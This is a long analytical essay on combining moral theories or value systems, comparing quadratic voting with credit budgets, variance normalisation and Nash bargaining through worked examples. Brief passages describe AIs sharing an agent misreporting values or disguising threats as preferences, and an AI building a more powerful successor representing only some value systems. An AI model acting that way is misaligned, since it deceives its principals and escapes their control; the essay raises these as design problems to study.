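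The example depends on each project harming a different group. Suppose instead that all three projects harm C and benefit A and B. Each group then cares equally about all three and divides its credits evenly, which gives it about 1.9 votes per project. A and B outvote C by two to one on every project, and C loses 900. If the groups paid in money and each vote had the same chance of deciding the outcome, C would buy three times as many votes as either opponent and defeat every project. Credits therefore protect a minority with a few strong concerns among many weak ones, but not one that has a great deal at stake on every issue.

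## The case for normalising value functions directly

One person weighing several moral theories may already know how each theory values the options, and could then choose without a ballot. They would put the theories' value functions on a common scale, multiply each function by their credence in its theory, add the results and choose the option with the highest total. Choosing the scale is the hard part, because no theory specifies the multiplier for its own value function. Normalisation sets those multipliers by a rule.

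### Equal say and the choice of scale

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, judge such rules by a principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. In one of their examples, a person is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If this person assumes that both views put the same value on a saved life, they must not lie even to save billions of people.

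A statistical normalisation method rescales every theory's value function so that some statistic is the same for all of them. Ted Lockhart proposed equalising the range, the distance between the best and worst options. Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli objected that this choice was arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the distance from the mean to the worst option, or from the best option to the mean. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject those two alternatives by comparing a theory on which most options are fairly good and a few are terrible with the theory produced by reversing its values. The two theories should count equally, but each of these methods gives one much more weight than the other.

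Equalising ranges treats those two theories alike but ignores everything between the extremes. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory, which sorts all options into permitted and forbidden, and 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Equalising ranges makes the lie as bad for the absolutist as ten billion lives of agony are for the utilitarian, so Sophie must not lie. This would hold even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

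Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. Its square root is the standard deviation. In an invented example with 100 options, the absolutist scores 50 at 0 and 50 at 1, while the utilitarian scores one at 0, one at 1 and the other 98 at 0.5. The ranges are equal, but the standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.07. Compared with equalising the range, equalising the variance therefore gives the utilitarian's differences about seven times as much weight relative to the absolutist's. Whether that is enough to let Sophie lie depends on how rare the extreme outcomes are.

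### Two arguments for variance

The first argument is geometric. With n options, a value function is a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that is indifferent between all the options lies on the line where every coordinate is equal, and has no influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine each theory starting on that line with the same amount of credit, which it uses to move away from it. With straight-line distance, how far a theory moves is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, so equal credit means equal variance. A theory that scores two options at −4 and 1 is about 3.5 from the line, and one that scores them at 3 and 4 is about 0.7 from it. Giving the two theories equal influence requires stretching the second theory's scale fivefold relative to the first.

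Other distance measures lead to other methods. Summing the absolute differences gives the average distance from the median option, and taking only the largest difference gives the range. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance is not obviously the right choice.

Their second argument concerns voting power. Suppose a decision-maker who does not yet know how their credence will be divided among theories adds a tiny amount of credence to one theory. The chance that this swings a choice between two options is proportional to the gap between the options on that theory's scale. If it does swing the choice, the theory gains the size of that gap. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the square of the gap, and averaging the squared gaps over all pairs of options gives twice the variance of the theory's values. The derivation of the quadratic price similarly multiplied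 a chance by a loss.

If only the chance of a swing mattered, the argument would favour equalising the average absolute gap instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find it more natural to count the size of the gain too, because winning a decision about a pinprick matters less to a utilitarian than winning one about a million lives. They tentatively conclude that variance is the best statistic, since it is the only one that both arguments support. MacAskill and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *Moral Uncertainty* and call the method variance voting, although it involves no actual voting. They recommend it for theories that have interval scales but share no common scale.

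### Why sincere quadratic voting gives the same result

For separate yes-or-no proposals, variance normalisation and sincere quadratic voting from equal budgets agree exactly. No published source appears to state this, but the derivation is short. List every combination of passed and failed proposals, and give each combination equal weight. A proposal in which a system has stake s passes in half of them, adding s, and fails in the other half, adding 0. Its contribution is always s/2 away from its average, so its variance is s²/4. The proposals vary independently across the list, so their variances add up:

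variance = (sum of the squares of all the system's stakes) ÷ 4

Dividing a stake by the standard deviation therefore gives 2 × stake ÷ √(sum of squares). The sincere ballot was √B × stake ÷ √(sum of squares). The two differ only by a constant factor that is the same for every system, so the same proposals pass. If credences differ, the two methods still agree as long as the decision-maker multiplies each delegate's votes by the credence in its system.

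In the running example, each system's squared stakes add up to 81, so each has a variance of 20.25 and a standard deviation of 4.5. All three proposals pass, as they did under quadratic voting. Doubling Nature's numbers, which defeated the building programme when the stakes were added at face value, now makes no difference, because Nature's standard deviation doubles too.

The match is also a reason to use straight-line distance. That distance corresponds to the quadratic price, the only one of its kind that makes votes proportional to stakes. So variance is the measure under which a delegate that could fill in its own ballot would report its true values, at least when every vote is equally likely to matter.

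Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained software agents on simple versions of the trolley problem. In their first method, Nash voting, each moral theory has an equal budget and votes for or against every action at each step. The agent weights each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. They tried both a linear rule, where a vote uses budget in proportion to its size, and a quadratic rule, where it uses budget in proportion to its square. The quadratic version seems to be the closest anyone has come to running a moral parliament on voice credits, though it chooses one action at a time instead of voting on a list of proposals.

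The quadratic price gave less stable results than the flat one, which Ecoffet and Lehman used for their main experiments. Nash voting also encouraged tactical voting. A theory that only slightly preferred one action might spend its whole budget on it, and a theory with little at stake in an episode had no reason to spend less. Their second method, variance voting, avoids this by reading each theory's values from the trained agent, dividing them by a standard deviation and weighting them by credence. They show that, under certain assumptions, a form of variance voting arises from Nash voting when theories can choose only how to scale and shift their value functions, rather than choosing each vote separately.

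If a decision-maker can read the value functions, a ballot gives at best the same answer as normalising them directly, and tactical voting may make it worse. MacAskill and colleagues point out that theories cannot lie, and that a person who misstates what a theory implies deceives only themselves.

Companies or AIs that share an agent can keep their values private, so a normaliser would have to rely on their reports. But a party that can report any value function has the same choices as a delegate with a credit budget, because rescaling and the budget both fix the sum of the squares. Quadratic voting therefore protects against misreporting no better than normalised reports do, though both are safer than unlimited scores. Its advantage is that a party can vote without disclosing its values or writing them down as a formula.

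### Where the match fails

The derivation assumes that the stakes of separate decisions add up. Suppose Welfare values having exactly one of two clinics at 10, and having both or neither at 0. Opening the first clinic is worth +10 if the second stays closed and −10 if it opens, which averages to 0. The same is true of the second, so if Welfare votes sincerely on each clinic separately, it will leave its ballot blank. But the values of the four combinations are 0, 10, 10 and 0, with a variance of 25, so normalising the whole value function gives Welfare as much say as any other value system.

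Delegates could instead vote on whole combinations, or on any set of more than two rival options. By the same reasoning as before, the best ballot is then the system's own value function with its mean subtracted, if every pair of options is equally likely to be tied for first place. This condition will often fail. If two options are clearly ahead, votes on the others are wasted, so a delegate will move its credits to the leaders, whereas normalisation does not depend on which options are ahead.

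The weights on the combinations also matter. A proposal that passes in a fraction q of the weighted combinations contributes q(1 − q)s² to the variance instead of s²/4. Suppose the building programme passes in only 1% of them, and the other two proposals still pass in half. Welfare's stake of 8 in the programme adds little to its variance, so normalising gives more weight to its other stakes. The standard deviations become about 2.2 for Welfare, 4.5 for Liberty and 4.1 for Nature. Their normalised stakes in the repeal are −1.81, +1.79 and −0.25, so it fails, although it passes under quadratic voting.

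### Normalising over one decision or over all of them

Narrow normalisation equalises the variance within each decision separately. Broad normalisation equalises it across all the decisions a person might face, weighted by how likely each is. The difference is large when the decision is a single yes-or-no proposal. Narrow normalisation then gives every system the same influence for or against, so the result is a majority vote weighted by credence. Applied to the three proposals one at a time, it passes only the land reserve. Credit budgets have the same limitation when the agenda has only one item.

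Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour the broad version, partly because every narrow method can lead to cyclic choices. Suppose someone has 40% credence in a theory that ranks C above B above A, 30% in one that ranks A above C above B, and 30% in one that ranks B above A above C. Given two options at a time, a narrow method would have them choose B over A and C over B, each with 70% support, but A over C with 60%. The broad version also allows a lie to matter much more to a Kantian than to a utilitarian.

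MacAskill and colleagues lean towards the narrow version, even though MacAskill and Ord co-wrote both works and published them in the same year. Their main practical reason is that hardly anyone could say where an option falls among all the options they might ever face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this but reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not how to make it, a reply that does not help anyone who has to run a scheme.

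A credit budget that covers a year's decisions is a possible compromise. Delegates can save credits for what matters most, and nobody has to calculate a variance over every conceivable choice, but the delegates do have to guess which decisions will come up. Ecoffet and Lehman instead averaged each theory's variance over the situations their agent could encounter under its current policy, which is practical for software that can run through the same small world many times.

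### Leicht's fixed sum

*Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness* (Leicht, 2023) proposes giving every theory the same number of points, divided among the options in proportion to how good they are according to that theory. No score can be negative. Leicht compares this to cumulative voting, but he isn't worried that theories would pile all their points on one option as voters might, because a theory has no interests of its own and so no motive to exaggerate.

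In Leicht's scheme, a theory shows high stakes by giving the options very different scores. He compares a world of a trillion people, each with a wellbeing of 100, with a world of a hundred people, each at 101. With 100 points to divide, total utilitarianism gives the larger world about 99.99 and the smaller 0.01, while average utilitarianism gives the smaller world 50.25 and the larger 49.75. Leicht thinks this correctly shows that the total view has more at stake. But the gap between the two scores is about 200 times as wide on the total view, so the average view would need a credence of roughly 99.5% to prevail, which is hard to see as equal influence.

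The result also depends on each scale's zero point. If average utilitarianism measured wellbeing from a baseline of 100, its scores would be 1 and 0, which would normalise to 100 and 0. A nearly indifferent theory would then register the strongest preference the scheme allows. Leicht lets theories without a natural zero choose their own, and considers such theories rare. Variance normalisation avoids the problem because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the variance.

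A fixed sum also gives more influence to a theory that strongly supports one option than to a theory that strongly opposes one. In Leicht's example, the first theory gives four options 1, 1, 1 and 97 points, and the second gives them 33, 32, 32 and 3. With equal credence in the two theories, the fourth option beats the first by 100 points to 34, although the second theory opposes it nearly as distinctly as the first supports it. If the theories are given equal variances instead, all four options nearly tie, and the fourth option narrowly loses to the first. Leicht replies that a theory with a stronger view about which option is best should have more influence when only one can be chosen. This gives too little weight to strong views about what to avoid, which the scheme cannot register properly without negative votes.

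Leicht suggests that a person might hold different credences for different types of decision when their stakes differ enormously. This can lead to outcomes that are worse according to every theory. Suppose one theory has stakes of +1 and −3 in two proposals, and another has −3 and +1. Someone who trusts only the first theory on the first proposal, and only the second theory on the second, will pass both, for a total of −2 on each theory. Szabo and Modgil prove a related result about single choices. Under certain aggregation rules, adjusting credences freely to context can result in ranking one action above another that every theory ranks higher.

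### Objections to variance normalisation

One objection is that the variance depends on how finely someone describes the options. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with four options and two theories, each with a variance of 54. Splitting one option into two versions that don't differ morally changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, which would reduce the second theory's influence. They reply that options need weights, and that the two versions should share the weight of the original. This solves the splitting problem, but someone has to choose the weights, and the repeal example shows that the choice can decide the outcome. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the probabilities a person would assign to the options before seeing any evidence, but several parties sharing an agent may not agree on those probabilities.

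Another objection is that adding normalised values can leave a minority with nothing. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, study groups that choose one scoring rule for repeated use, for example to allocate kidneys or guide a language model's training. Each type of voter has preferred weights on the features of the items to be ranked, and these weights are scaled to a standard length. If two types have exactly opposite weights, averaging them by population share produces a rule that ranks every pair of items as the larger type prefers. The same arithmetic applies to variance normalisation when two value systems have opposite stakes on every issue.

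Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which treats each set of weights as a direction and minimises the average squared angle to them. They prove that, if the items are spread evenly in all directions, its rankings agree with each type on at least that type's share of the comparisons over the long run. For example, if two types with opposite weights make up 60% and 40%, the angular mean lies 72 degrees from the majority and agrees with it on 60% of comparisons, and lies 108 degrees from the minority and agrees with it on 40%.

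But with only two features, it does this by giving most of the weight to a combination of features that neither type cares about, which in effect settles many comparisons by lottery. People might accept a lottery as fair. When one person is unsure between two moral theories, following the likelier one seems more sensible than a lottery, since no exchange could benefit both. Where exchanges are possible, delegates who bargain might protect a minority better, because they can refuse terms they would have to accept if normalised values were added up. Exact opposition may also be unusual. In the three real datasets that Baharav and colleagues tested, voters agreed enough that every rule met the standard of proportionality, until the researchers selected subsets with more disagreement.

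The opposite worry is fanaticism, where a theory with little credence dominates decisions. Equal variances limit this, but an unlikely theory can still win on an issue it cares about above all else. Suppose one theory cares about only one of 10,000 equally weighted issues, while its rival cares equally about all of them. After normalisation, the first theory's stake in its issue is 100 times its rival's, so it wins there with a credence of 2%. It has no influence on the other 9,999 issues, so this looks more like a reasonable division of influence than fanaticism.

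*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines fanaticism formally and offers two rules that avoid it. One averages the theories' values after discarding the most extreme, and the other uses the median. Such rules can disregard an intense minority as well as the fanatics. In the running example, the median stake is −1 for the building programme, −1 for the repeal and +4 for the reserve. If the median decides each proposal separately, only the reserve passes, as under majority rule.

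## The case for letting delegates bargain

Delegates bargain by trading support across issues. Each trade needs the consent of the delegates making it, whereas normalisation adds up value functions without anyone's consent. How much a value system cares about an issue shows in what its delegate will give up elsewhere to win it. Each delegate compares only its own gains with its own losses, so nobody has to put the value systems on a common scale.

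### Trading votes

Suppose a legislature has 100 members, split evenly between two parties, and a tied bill fails. Each party has a bill worth +10 to itself and −1 to the other party. If all members vote by party interest, both bills fail 50 to 50 and both parties get 0. But if one member from each party agree to vote for each other's bills, both bills pass 51 to 49 and each party gains 9.

Sincere quadratic voting gets the same result. With 101 credits, each party casts ten votes for its own bill and one against the other's. A trade also guarantees that neither party ends up worse off by its own standards, because either could have refused.

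The guarantee covers only the parties to the deal. In the running example, majority rule passes only the land reserve. Welfare's delegate can offer to support the repeal if Liberty's delegate supports the building programme. All three proposals then pass, as they do under quadratic voting, and Nature's payoff falls from 8 to 3.

This deal isn't stable either. Nature's delegate can offer Liberty's delegate a better one, in which the repeal and the reserve pass but the building programme fails. Liberty then gets 12 instead of 11 and Nature gets 7 instead of 3, but Welfare falls from 5 to −3. Welfare's delegate can then offer Nature's delegate a return to the original outcome, in which only the reserve passes, and both of them do better. For each of the eight possible combinations, some pair of delegates prefers another combination and has the votes to impose it.

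A coalition could escape this cycle by making its deal permanent. In the LessWrong thread *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a participant in two research workshops describes this as an unsolved problem for AI. An AI that combines several value systems by something like a vote might build a more powerful successor that represents only some of them, since every system the successor includes would vote for it. The workshops found no voting rule that reliably prevented this.

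### The moral parliament's rules

Bostrom developed the moral parliament with Toby Ord, and its rules are meant to stop a majority from ignoring everyone else. In Newberry and Ord's version, each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, delegates may swap votes across motions, propose new options or agree on a compromise. They believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins.

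The false belief that a lottery will decide each vote gives the majority a reason to negotiate. If 51 of 100 delegates represent one theory, they can win any ordinary vote without anyone else's support. But if they expect a lottery, a group of ten delegates controls a tenth of the chance on every motion, so its support is worth bargaining for. Deciding the result by counting the votes instead avoids the risk of drawing an option that almost everyone rejects.

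Newberry and Ord accept that members of a real parliament would eventually see through the trick, and they stipulate that the imaginary delegates don't. Nobody can stipulate that for companies or AIs that share an agent, so those parties would have to run a real lottery or do without one. The trick can also hurt the minority it is meant to protect. If a theory has 30% of the delegates, they might turn down a small but certain concession to keep what they believe is a 30% chance of getting their favourite option. Their real chance is zero if the other 70% vote together.

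Delegates can use their bargaining power according to the stakes only if the parliament considers several decisions together. Newberry and Ord concede that a parliament that takes narrow decisions one at a time can make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another series it could have chosen. In such a parliament, a delegate cannot give up a minor decision now in exchange for a major one later.

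*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives an example in which Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism, which slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Her other 50% is in a common-sense theory that strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. If the theories bargain over each choice separately, they have nothing to trade and settle both by a coin flip. With the paper's numbers, each theory then gets an expected value of 0. If they bargain over both choices at once, Jenny lets the two die and funds the work on extinction risk, which is worth 9 to each theory.

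Newberry and Ord note that the problem would disappear if the parliament settled every decision of a lifetime at once, but that doing so would be hopelessly complex. Credit budgets have an advantage here because a delegate can save credits without finding a partner or describing the later decision in advance.

### The Nash solution

To predict what delegates would agree on, a theory of bargaining needs a default outcome, which is what happens if talks fail. Each party's gain from a deal is its payoff under the deal minus its payoff under the default. John Nash's 1950 solution is the deal with the largest product of gains, where a deal may include a lottery. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, illustrate how this favours even division. Gains of 4 and 4 have a product of 16, which beats the product of 12 from gains of 2 and 6.

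Multiplying one party's values by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same deal still wins. Nash showed that only his rule has this property and also meets three other conditions: it never selects a deal if another is better for someone and worse for nobody, it treats identical parties alike, and its choice stays the same if an option it would not have chosen is removed.

For theories with unequal credences, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each theory's gain to the power of its credence before multiplying. Splitting a theory into two identical theories that share its credence doesn't increase its influence, because the two exponents add up to the original one.

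Cotton-Barratt used a small example in the LessWrong thread to test whether bargaining differs from normalisation. Two theories disagree about two decisions, only one of which will come up. Each decision is equally likely, and the theories' delegates bargain before they know which it will be. The stronger theory has a credence of 2/3.

| | Stake in first decision | Stake in second decision |
|---|---|---|
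| Stronger theory (credence 2/3) | 2 | 1 |
| Weaker theory (credence 1/3) | 1 | 2 |

The two theories have the same stakes but in reverse order, so any normalisation that treats them equally gives both the same scale. When the stakes are weighted by credence, the theory with more credence wins the first decision by 4/3 to 1/3, and the two tie on the second at 2/3 each.

For the Nash solution, suppose that if talks fail, a lottery weighted by credence picks one theory to decide. A theory that always got its way would expect 1.5, the average of its two stakes. The default is therefore worth 2/3 × 1.5 = 1 to the stronger theory and 1/3 × 1.5 = 0.5 to the weaker. The best deal gives the stronger theory the first decision outright, because that decision matters more to it and less to its rival. Let y be the chance that the stronger theory also gets its way on the second:

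stronger theory's gain = (1 + y/2) − 1 = y/2

weaker theory's gain = (1 − y) − 0.5 = 0.5 − y

The product of these gains is largest when y is 1/4. If bargaining power matches credence, so that the gains are raised to the powers 2/3 and 1/3, y rises to 1/3.

Cotton-Barratt concluded that the parliament differs from every normalisation procedure. The calculations at a credence of exactly 2/3 don't quite show this, because normalisation then produces a tie, which is compatible with any lottery between the options. The difference is clear at a credence of 70%, where normalisation gives the stronger theory both decisions and leaves the weaker one with 0. Sincere quadratic voting with votes weighted by credence does the same. Under the Nash solution, the stronger theory has only a 32.5% chance of getting its way on the second decision, or 41.5% if bargaining power follows credence. The weaker theory's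 delegate would expect 0.45 if talks failed, so it would never accept 0.

Newberry and Ord also argue that delegates who bargain could find compromises that a method that adds up values would miss. Suppose one theory rates options A, B and C at 10, 1 and 5, and another rates them at 1, 10 and 5. However someone weights the two theories, A or B will have a weighted average of at least 5.5, so adding up values will never favor C. Newberry and Ord think compromises like C are often the most appropriate choice.

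But the delegates can do even better by agreeing to flip a coin between A and B. The flip is worth 5.5 under each theory, so both delegates should prefer it to C, and the Nash solution selects it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this troubling. In their example, James wants to divide a donation between poverty relief and animal welfare because he is unsure how to compare them. If each theory's value rises in proportion to the money its cause receives, the Nash solution treats dividing the donation as no better than a suitably weighted coin flip that gives one cause all the money. They doubt that people like James would be equally happy with the coin flip.

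In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked bargaining below at least one version of adding up values, mainly because of these lotteries and because bargaining's verdict depends on which decisions are bundled together. When they published the paper in 2024 as *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they called it an open question whether bargaining or a version of normalisation was better.

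### How the default outcome shapes the deal

In the running example, suppose a lottery picks one of the three systems to decide everything if talks fail. Welfare would pass the building programme and the reserve, Liberty would pass the repeal and the reserve, and Nature would pass only the reserve. The reserve is therefore certain to pass, and the other two proposals each have a one-in-three chance. The expected payoffs are 2⅓ for Welfare and 6⅓ each for Liberty and Nature.

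No deal can improve on this lottery for all three. Raising the chance of either or both proposals hurts Nature. Lowering the programme's chance hurts Welfare unless the repeal's chance falls at least twice as far, and a fall that large hurts Liberty. Lowering the repeal's chance without lowering the programme's also hurts Liberty. So the delegates keep the lottery. Nature gets more than twice the 3 it would get under quadratic voting, but the payoffs sum to 15 instead of 19.

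If the decision-maker followed Newberry and Ord in counting the votes instead of running the lottery, the programme and the repeal would each have one vote in favour and two against. Both would fail, the same outcome as under majority rule. Welfare's delegate would receive 1 after settling for an expected 2⅓.

The choice of default protects nature more than the bargaining does. The table shows the Nash solution for four defaults, with equal bargaining power, and the quadratic voting result for comparison. The reserve passes in every case.

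| If talks fail | Chance of building programme | Chance of repeal | Welfare | Liberty | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority vote settles each proposal | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| A random system decides | 33% | 33% | 2.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Each system gets its worst efficient payoff | 44% | 72% | 1.6 | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| Nothing passes | 98% | 68% | 6.2 | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| (Quadratic voting) | 100% | 100% | 5.0 | 11.0 | 3.0 |

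If nothing passes when talks fail, Nature loses a reserve worth 8 to it, so its delegate will accept almost anything to save the reserve, including a building programme that is nearly certain to go ahead. Welfare gains only 1 from the reserve, so its delegate can hold out for more. An outcome is efficient if it cannot be improved for one system without harming another, and a system's "worst efficient payoff" is the lowest payoff it can get from any such outcome.

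Companies that share an agent may have a real default if talks fail, such as dissolving the venture. Moral theories have none, because their talks are imaginary and nothing happens when they fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whichever default makes the bargaining theory give satisfactory results. Contributors to the LessWrong thread proposed using each theory's worst outcome, the way a typical person lives, or a lottery weighted by credence. Choosing a default stipulates how much influence each system starts with, just as setting an equal budget does. An equal budget has the advantage that everyone can see what it stipulates before the agenda is known.

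### Giving theories resources to spend

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd derives the default from ownership. Each theory has an imaginary agent who owns a share of the decision-maker's money and time, proportional to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. The agents may spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another. Someone with 60% credence that global health charities are best and 40% that climate charities are would split their donations 60 to 40, unless both agents preferred another arrangement.

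Contracts let the agents concentrate on what matters most to them. In one of Lloyd's examples, a person has equal credence in two theories and receives 100 units of a resource now and another 100 later. The first theory values D at 10 per unit, E at 2 and F at 1, while the second values D at 1, E at 2 and F at 10. The person can buy D or E now, and E or F later. Without a contract, each agent spends its 50 units each time on the available option it values more. They end up with 50 units of D, 100 of E and 50 of F, worth 750 on each theory. If the second agent agrees to buy D now and the first agrees to buy F later, the result is worth 1,100 on each theory.

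Many choices don't involve a divisible resource. For these, Lloyd gives each agent lottery tickets in proportion to credence, and the winner decides. The agents can trade tickets or agree on an action before the draw. In a forum comment, Lloyd adds that one agent may pay another not to use a decision in a way the first considers harmful, which gives the deciding agent a reason to take the harm into account.

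Lloyd avoids the Nash solution partly because it gives risk-averse theories less. Suppose the theory that favours global health has 60% credence but is risk-averse and values a share h of the money at √h. Its agent will accept a smaller share to avoid the chance of getting nothing, so the Nash solution gives global health only about half the money. The Nash solution also requires every theory to value a lottery at the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes, but some moral theories don't.

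Under Lloyd's alternative, each agent ranks the efficient deals that leave nobody worse off than the default, and the deal whose lowest place in anyone's ranking is highest wins. If three agents rank three deals XYZ, ZYX and YXZ, Y wins because it is the only deal nobody ranks last. This method works for theories that can only rank their options, but it ignores how strongly agents prefer one deal to another. Y would still win if the first agent thought it barely better than Z and far worse than X.

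Kaczmarek and colleagues keep the ownership model but return to the Nash solution for theories on which the size of the gaps between options is meaningful. In their main example, Jane is torn equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. Total utilitarianism favours funding a fertility charity, and anti-natalism favours funding a contraception charity. If she divides her money equally between them, the effects cancel out and the result is worth 0 on both theories. A malaria charity is worth 3 on each theory, compared with 10 for that theory's favourite, so the two agents agree to give it all the money.

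Adding up the values would also favour the malaria charity here, but the two methods give different results when the credences are unequal. At 70% credence in total utilitarianism, the fertility charity has a weighted value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, against 3 for the malaria charity, so adding up the values would give it all the money. With a 70–30 division as the default and equal bargaining power, the Nash solution gives the fertility charity about 34% and the malaria charity the rest, which both theories prefer to the default.

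### Threats and the cost of reaching a deal

Bostrom wanted to rule out blackmail between delegates but said he had no full definition of what that would mean. What counts as blackmail matters a lot in the running example. Suppose again that, if talks fail, a lottery picks one value system to decide. Welfare's delegate announces that, if there is no deal and Welfare wins the lottery, it will reject the reserve. Welfare mildly favours the reserve, so it would lose 1 by carrying out the threat, while Nature would lose 8.

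The threat lowers the default payoffs to 2 for Welfare, 5 for Liberty and 3⅔ for Nature. The Nash solution now gives Welfare about 4.1, up from 2.3, while Nature falls from 6.3 to 4.8. Liberty rises to 7.8, although it made no threat. The reserve still passes, so Welfare never has to carry out its threat.

A person weighing moral theories alone can prevent threats by using each theory's real values to calculate what happens if bargaining fails. But companies or AIs with private values could disguise a threat as a sincere preference. A credit ballot doesn't need anyone's agreement, so a delegate gains no leverage by refusing a deal, although delegates might still make deals that exploit the quadratic price of votes.

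Even without threats, a party that doesn't mind if bargaining fails has a strong position. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that this can let an unlikely theory dictate a choice. Suppose a theory with 99% credence rates its favourite option at 1, its rival's favourite at 0 and the default at −1,000. The rival has 1% credence and rates its own favourite at 1 and both other outcomes at 0. The Nash solution chooses the rival's favourite for certain. Switching to the likelier theory's favourite would raise that theory's gain over the default only from 1,000 to 1,001, but would cut the rival's from 1 to 0. A small shift in that direction would reduce the rival's gain by a proportion about 1,000 times as large as the increase in the likelier theory's gain, which outweighs a 99-to-1 advantage in credence.

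Negotiation also takes a lot of information and effort. One contributor to the LessWrong thread argued that rational delegates would claim to hold every position as strongly as possible, so that others would have to offer more to change their votes. Another replied that imaginary delegates could be required to reveal their true values. That works for someone who knows what each theory implies, but that person could calculate the Nash solution directly, without any negotiation.

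Lloyd's version is especially demanding. The decision-maker must model every choice they have faced so far as if they had always held their present views, because Lloyd holds that old credences and old evidence shouldn't bind a person who has changed their mind. The contracts that the agents would have made under those views determine what to do now. Lloyd responds to the charge of complexity that rival theories are complicated too, and that a person could follow a simpler procedure that approximates the theory. Lloyd leaves finding such a procedure to future work.

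A credit budget could plausibly serve as such a procedure. Each delegate decides alone what to give up, and in the two-party legislature this achieves everything a negotiated trade would. But a credit budget can't give delegates the right to refuse, which is why Nature does much worse under quadratic voting than when a random system decides.

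## How many credits each value system should get

Nature's delegate cannot veto anything under quadratic voting, so its budget is its only protection. Giving every system 81 credits equalises only the sum of the squares of the votes each can cast. Whether this gives them equal influence depends on how large each system's stakes are, how widely those stakes are spread, and what counts as a separate system.

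### Systems with vast stakes

Multiplying all of Nature's stakes by 1,000 would leave its delegate's ballot unchanged at −4, −1 and +8, because only their proportions matter. If the decision-maker instead multiplied each system's stakes by its credence and added up the results, Nature's larger stakes would defeat both the building programme and the repeal at a credence of only 1%, with the other 99% divided evenly between Welfare and Liberty. A fixed budget prevents this kind of fanaticism, though a system could still change its ballot by inflating one stake relative to the others.

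The objection is that one system may really have more at stake. Imagine someone with 80% credence in a view that counts only human welfare and 20% in a view that also counts animals. Both views measure human welfare the same way, which plausibly gives them a common scale. A meat subsidy is worth +1 to humans and −10 to animals, so the stakes are +1 on the first view and −9 on the second. A new library is worth +1 on both. On the common scale, the subsidy has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the person should reject it. But if each view gets 81 credits to spend across the two proposals and votes are weighted by credence, the subsidy passes by about 3.3 votes, because equal budgets don't reflect how much more the second view has at stake.

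In quadratic voting with money, a rich voter buys more votes than a poor voter who cares just as much, because a dollar matters less to the rich voter. This does little harm when opinions don't depend on wealth, since rich voters are then on both sides. But when rich and poor disagree, a rich minority can defeat a poorer majority that has more at stake. Under equal credits, a value system with small stakes is like the rich voter, because it has credits to spare for minor issues. Three delegates are also too few for such differences to average out.

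MacAskill and colleagues accept part of this objection. Ted Lockhart had defended giving theories equal say by comparing them to voters, whose ballots count equally however strongly they feel. MacAskill and colleagues reply that if a decision is low-stakes according to a theory, the decision-maker should represent it as low-stakes for that theory. But they think equal say is reasonable when there is no fact about how two theories compare, because then it makes no sense to say that one has higher stakes in general.

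That reply doesn't help with the meat subsidy, where a common scale plausibly exists. In such cases, the decision-maker can average the two views' stakes, weighted by credence, before handing out credits, and give the combined view a single budget. The average stakes are −1 for the subsidy and +1 for the library, so the combined view's delegate votes against the subsidy. Credits then divide influence only between groups of views that have no common scale.

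### Narrow and wide concerns

With 81 credits each, a system that cares about only one proposal casts 9 votes on it, while a system that cares equally about that proposal and eight others casts 3 on each. If they disagree about the proposal they share, the first system wins 9 to 3, and the second decides the other eight.

That seems a fair division, but the wide system does much worse against several narrow ones. Suppose there are nine narrow systems, each opposing it on a different proposal. The wide system loses on all nine proposals by 9 votes to 3, although on each it faces only one opponent with the same budget and the other eight don't care. Utilitarianism has a view about almost everything, so it could easily end up in this position against theories with one strong concern each.

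People often consider a decision process fair if everyone has an equal opportunity to influence the outcome, even if they use it differently. Equal budgets meet this standard, since the wide system's delegate could also have cast 9 votes on any one proposal. But a delegate who represents a fixed set of values doesn't choose to care about nine things, so the opportunity to concentrate votes on one is of little use.

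Another test is how much each system can expect to gain from its votes. Let p be the chance that one more vote changes the outcome, and measure stakes in units that make each system's stake in a proposal equal its sincere votes on it. The narrow system expects to gain 9 × 9 × p = 81p. The wide system expects to gain 3 × 3 × p on each of nine proposals, which is also 81p. By this measure, the two have an equal say. But the narrow system has only 9 units at stake and the wide system has 27, so the narrow system can expect voting to secure three times as large a fraction of what it cares about.

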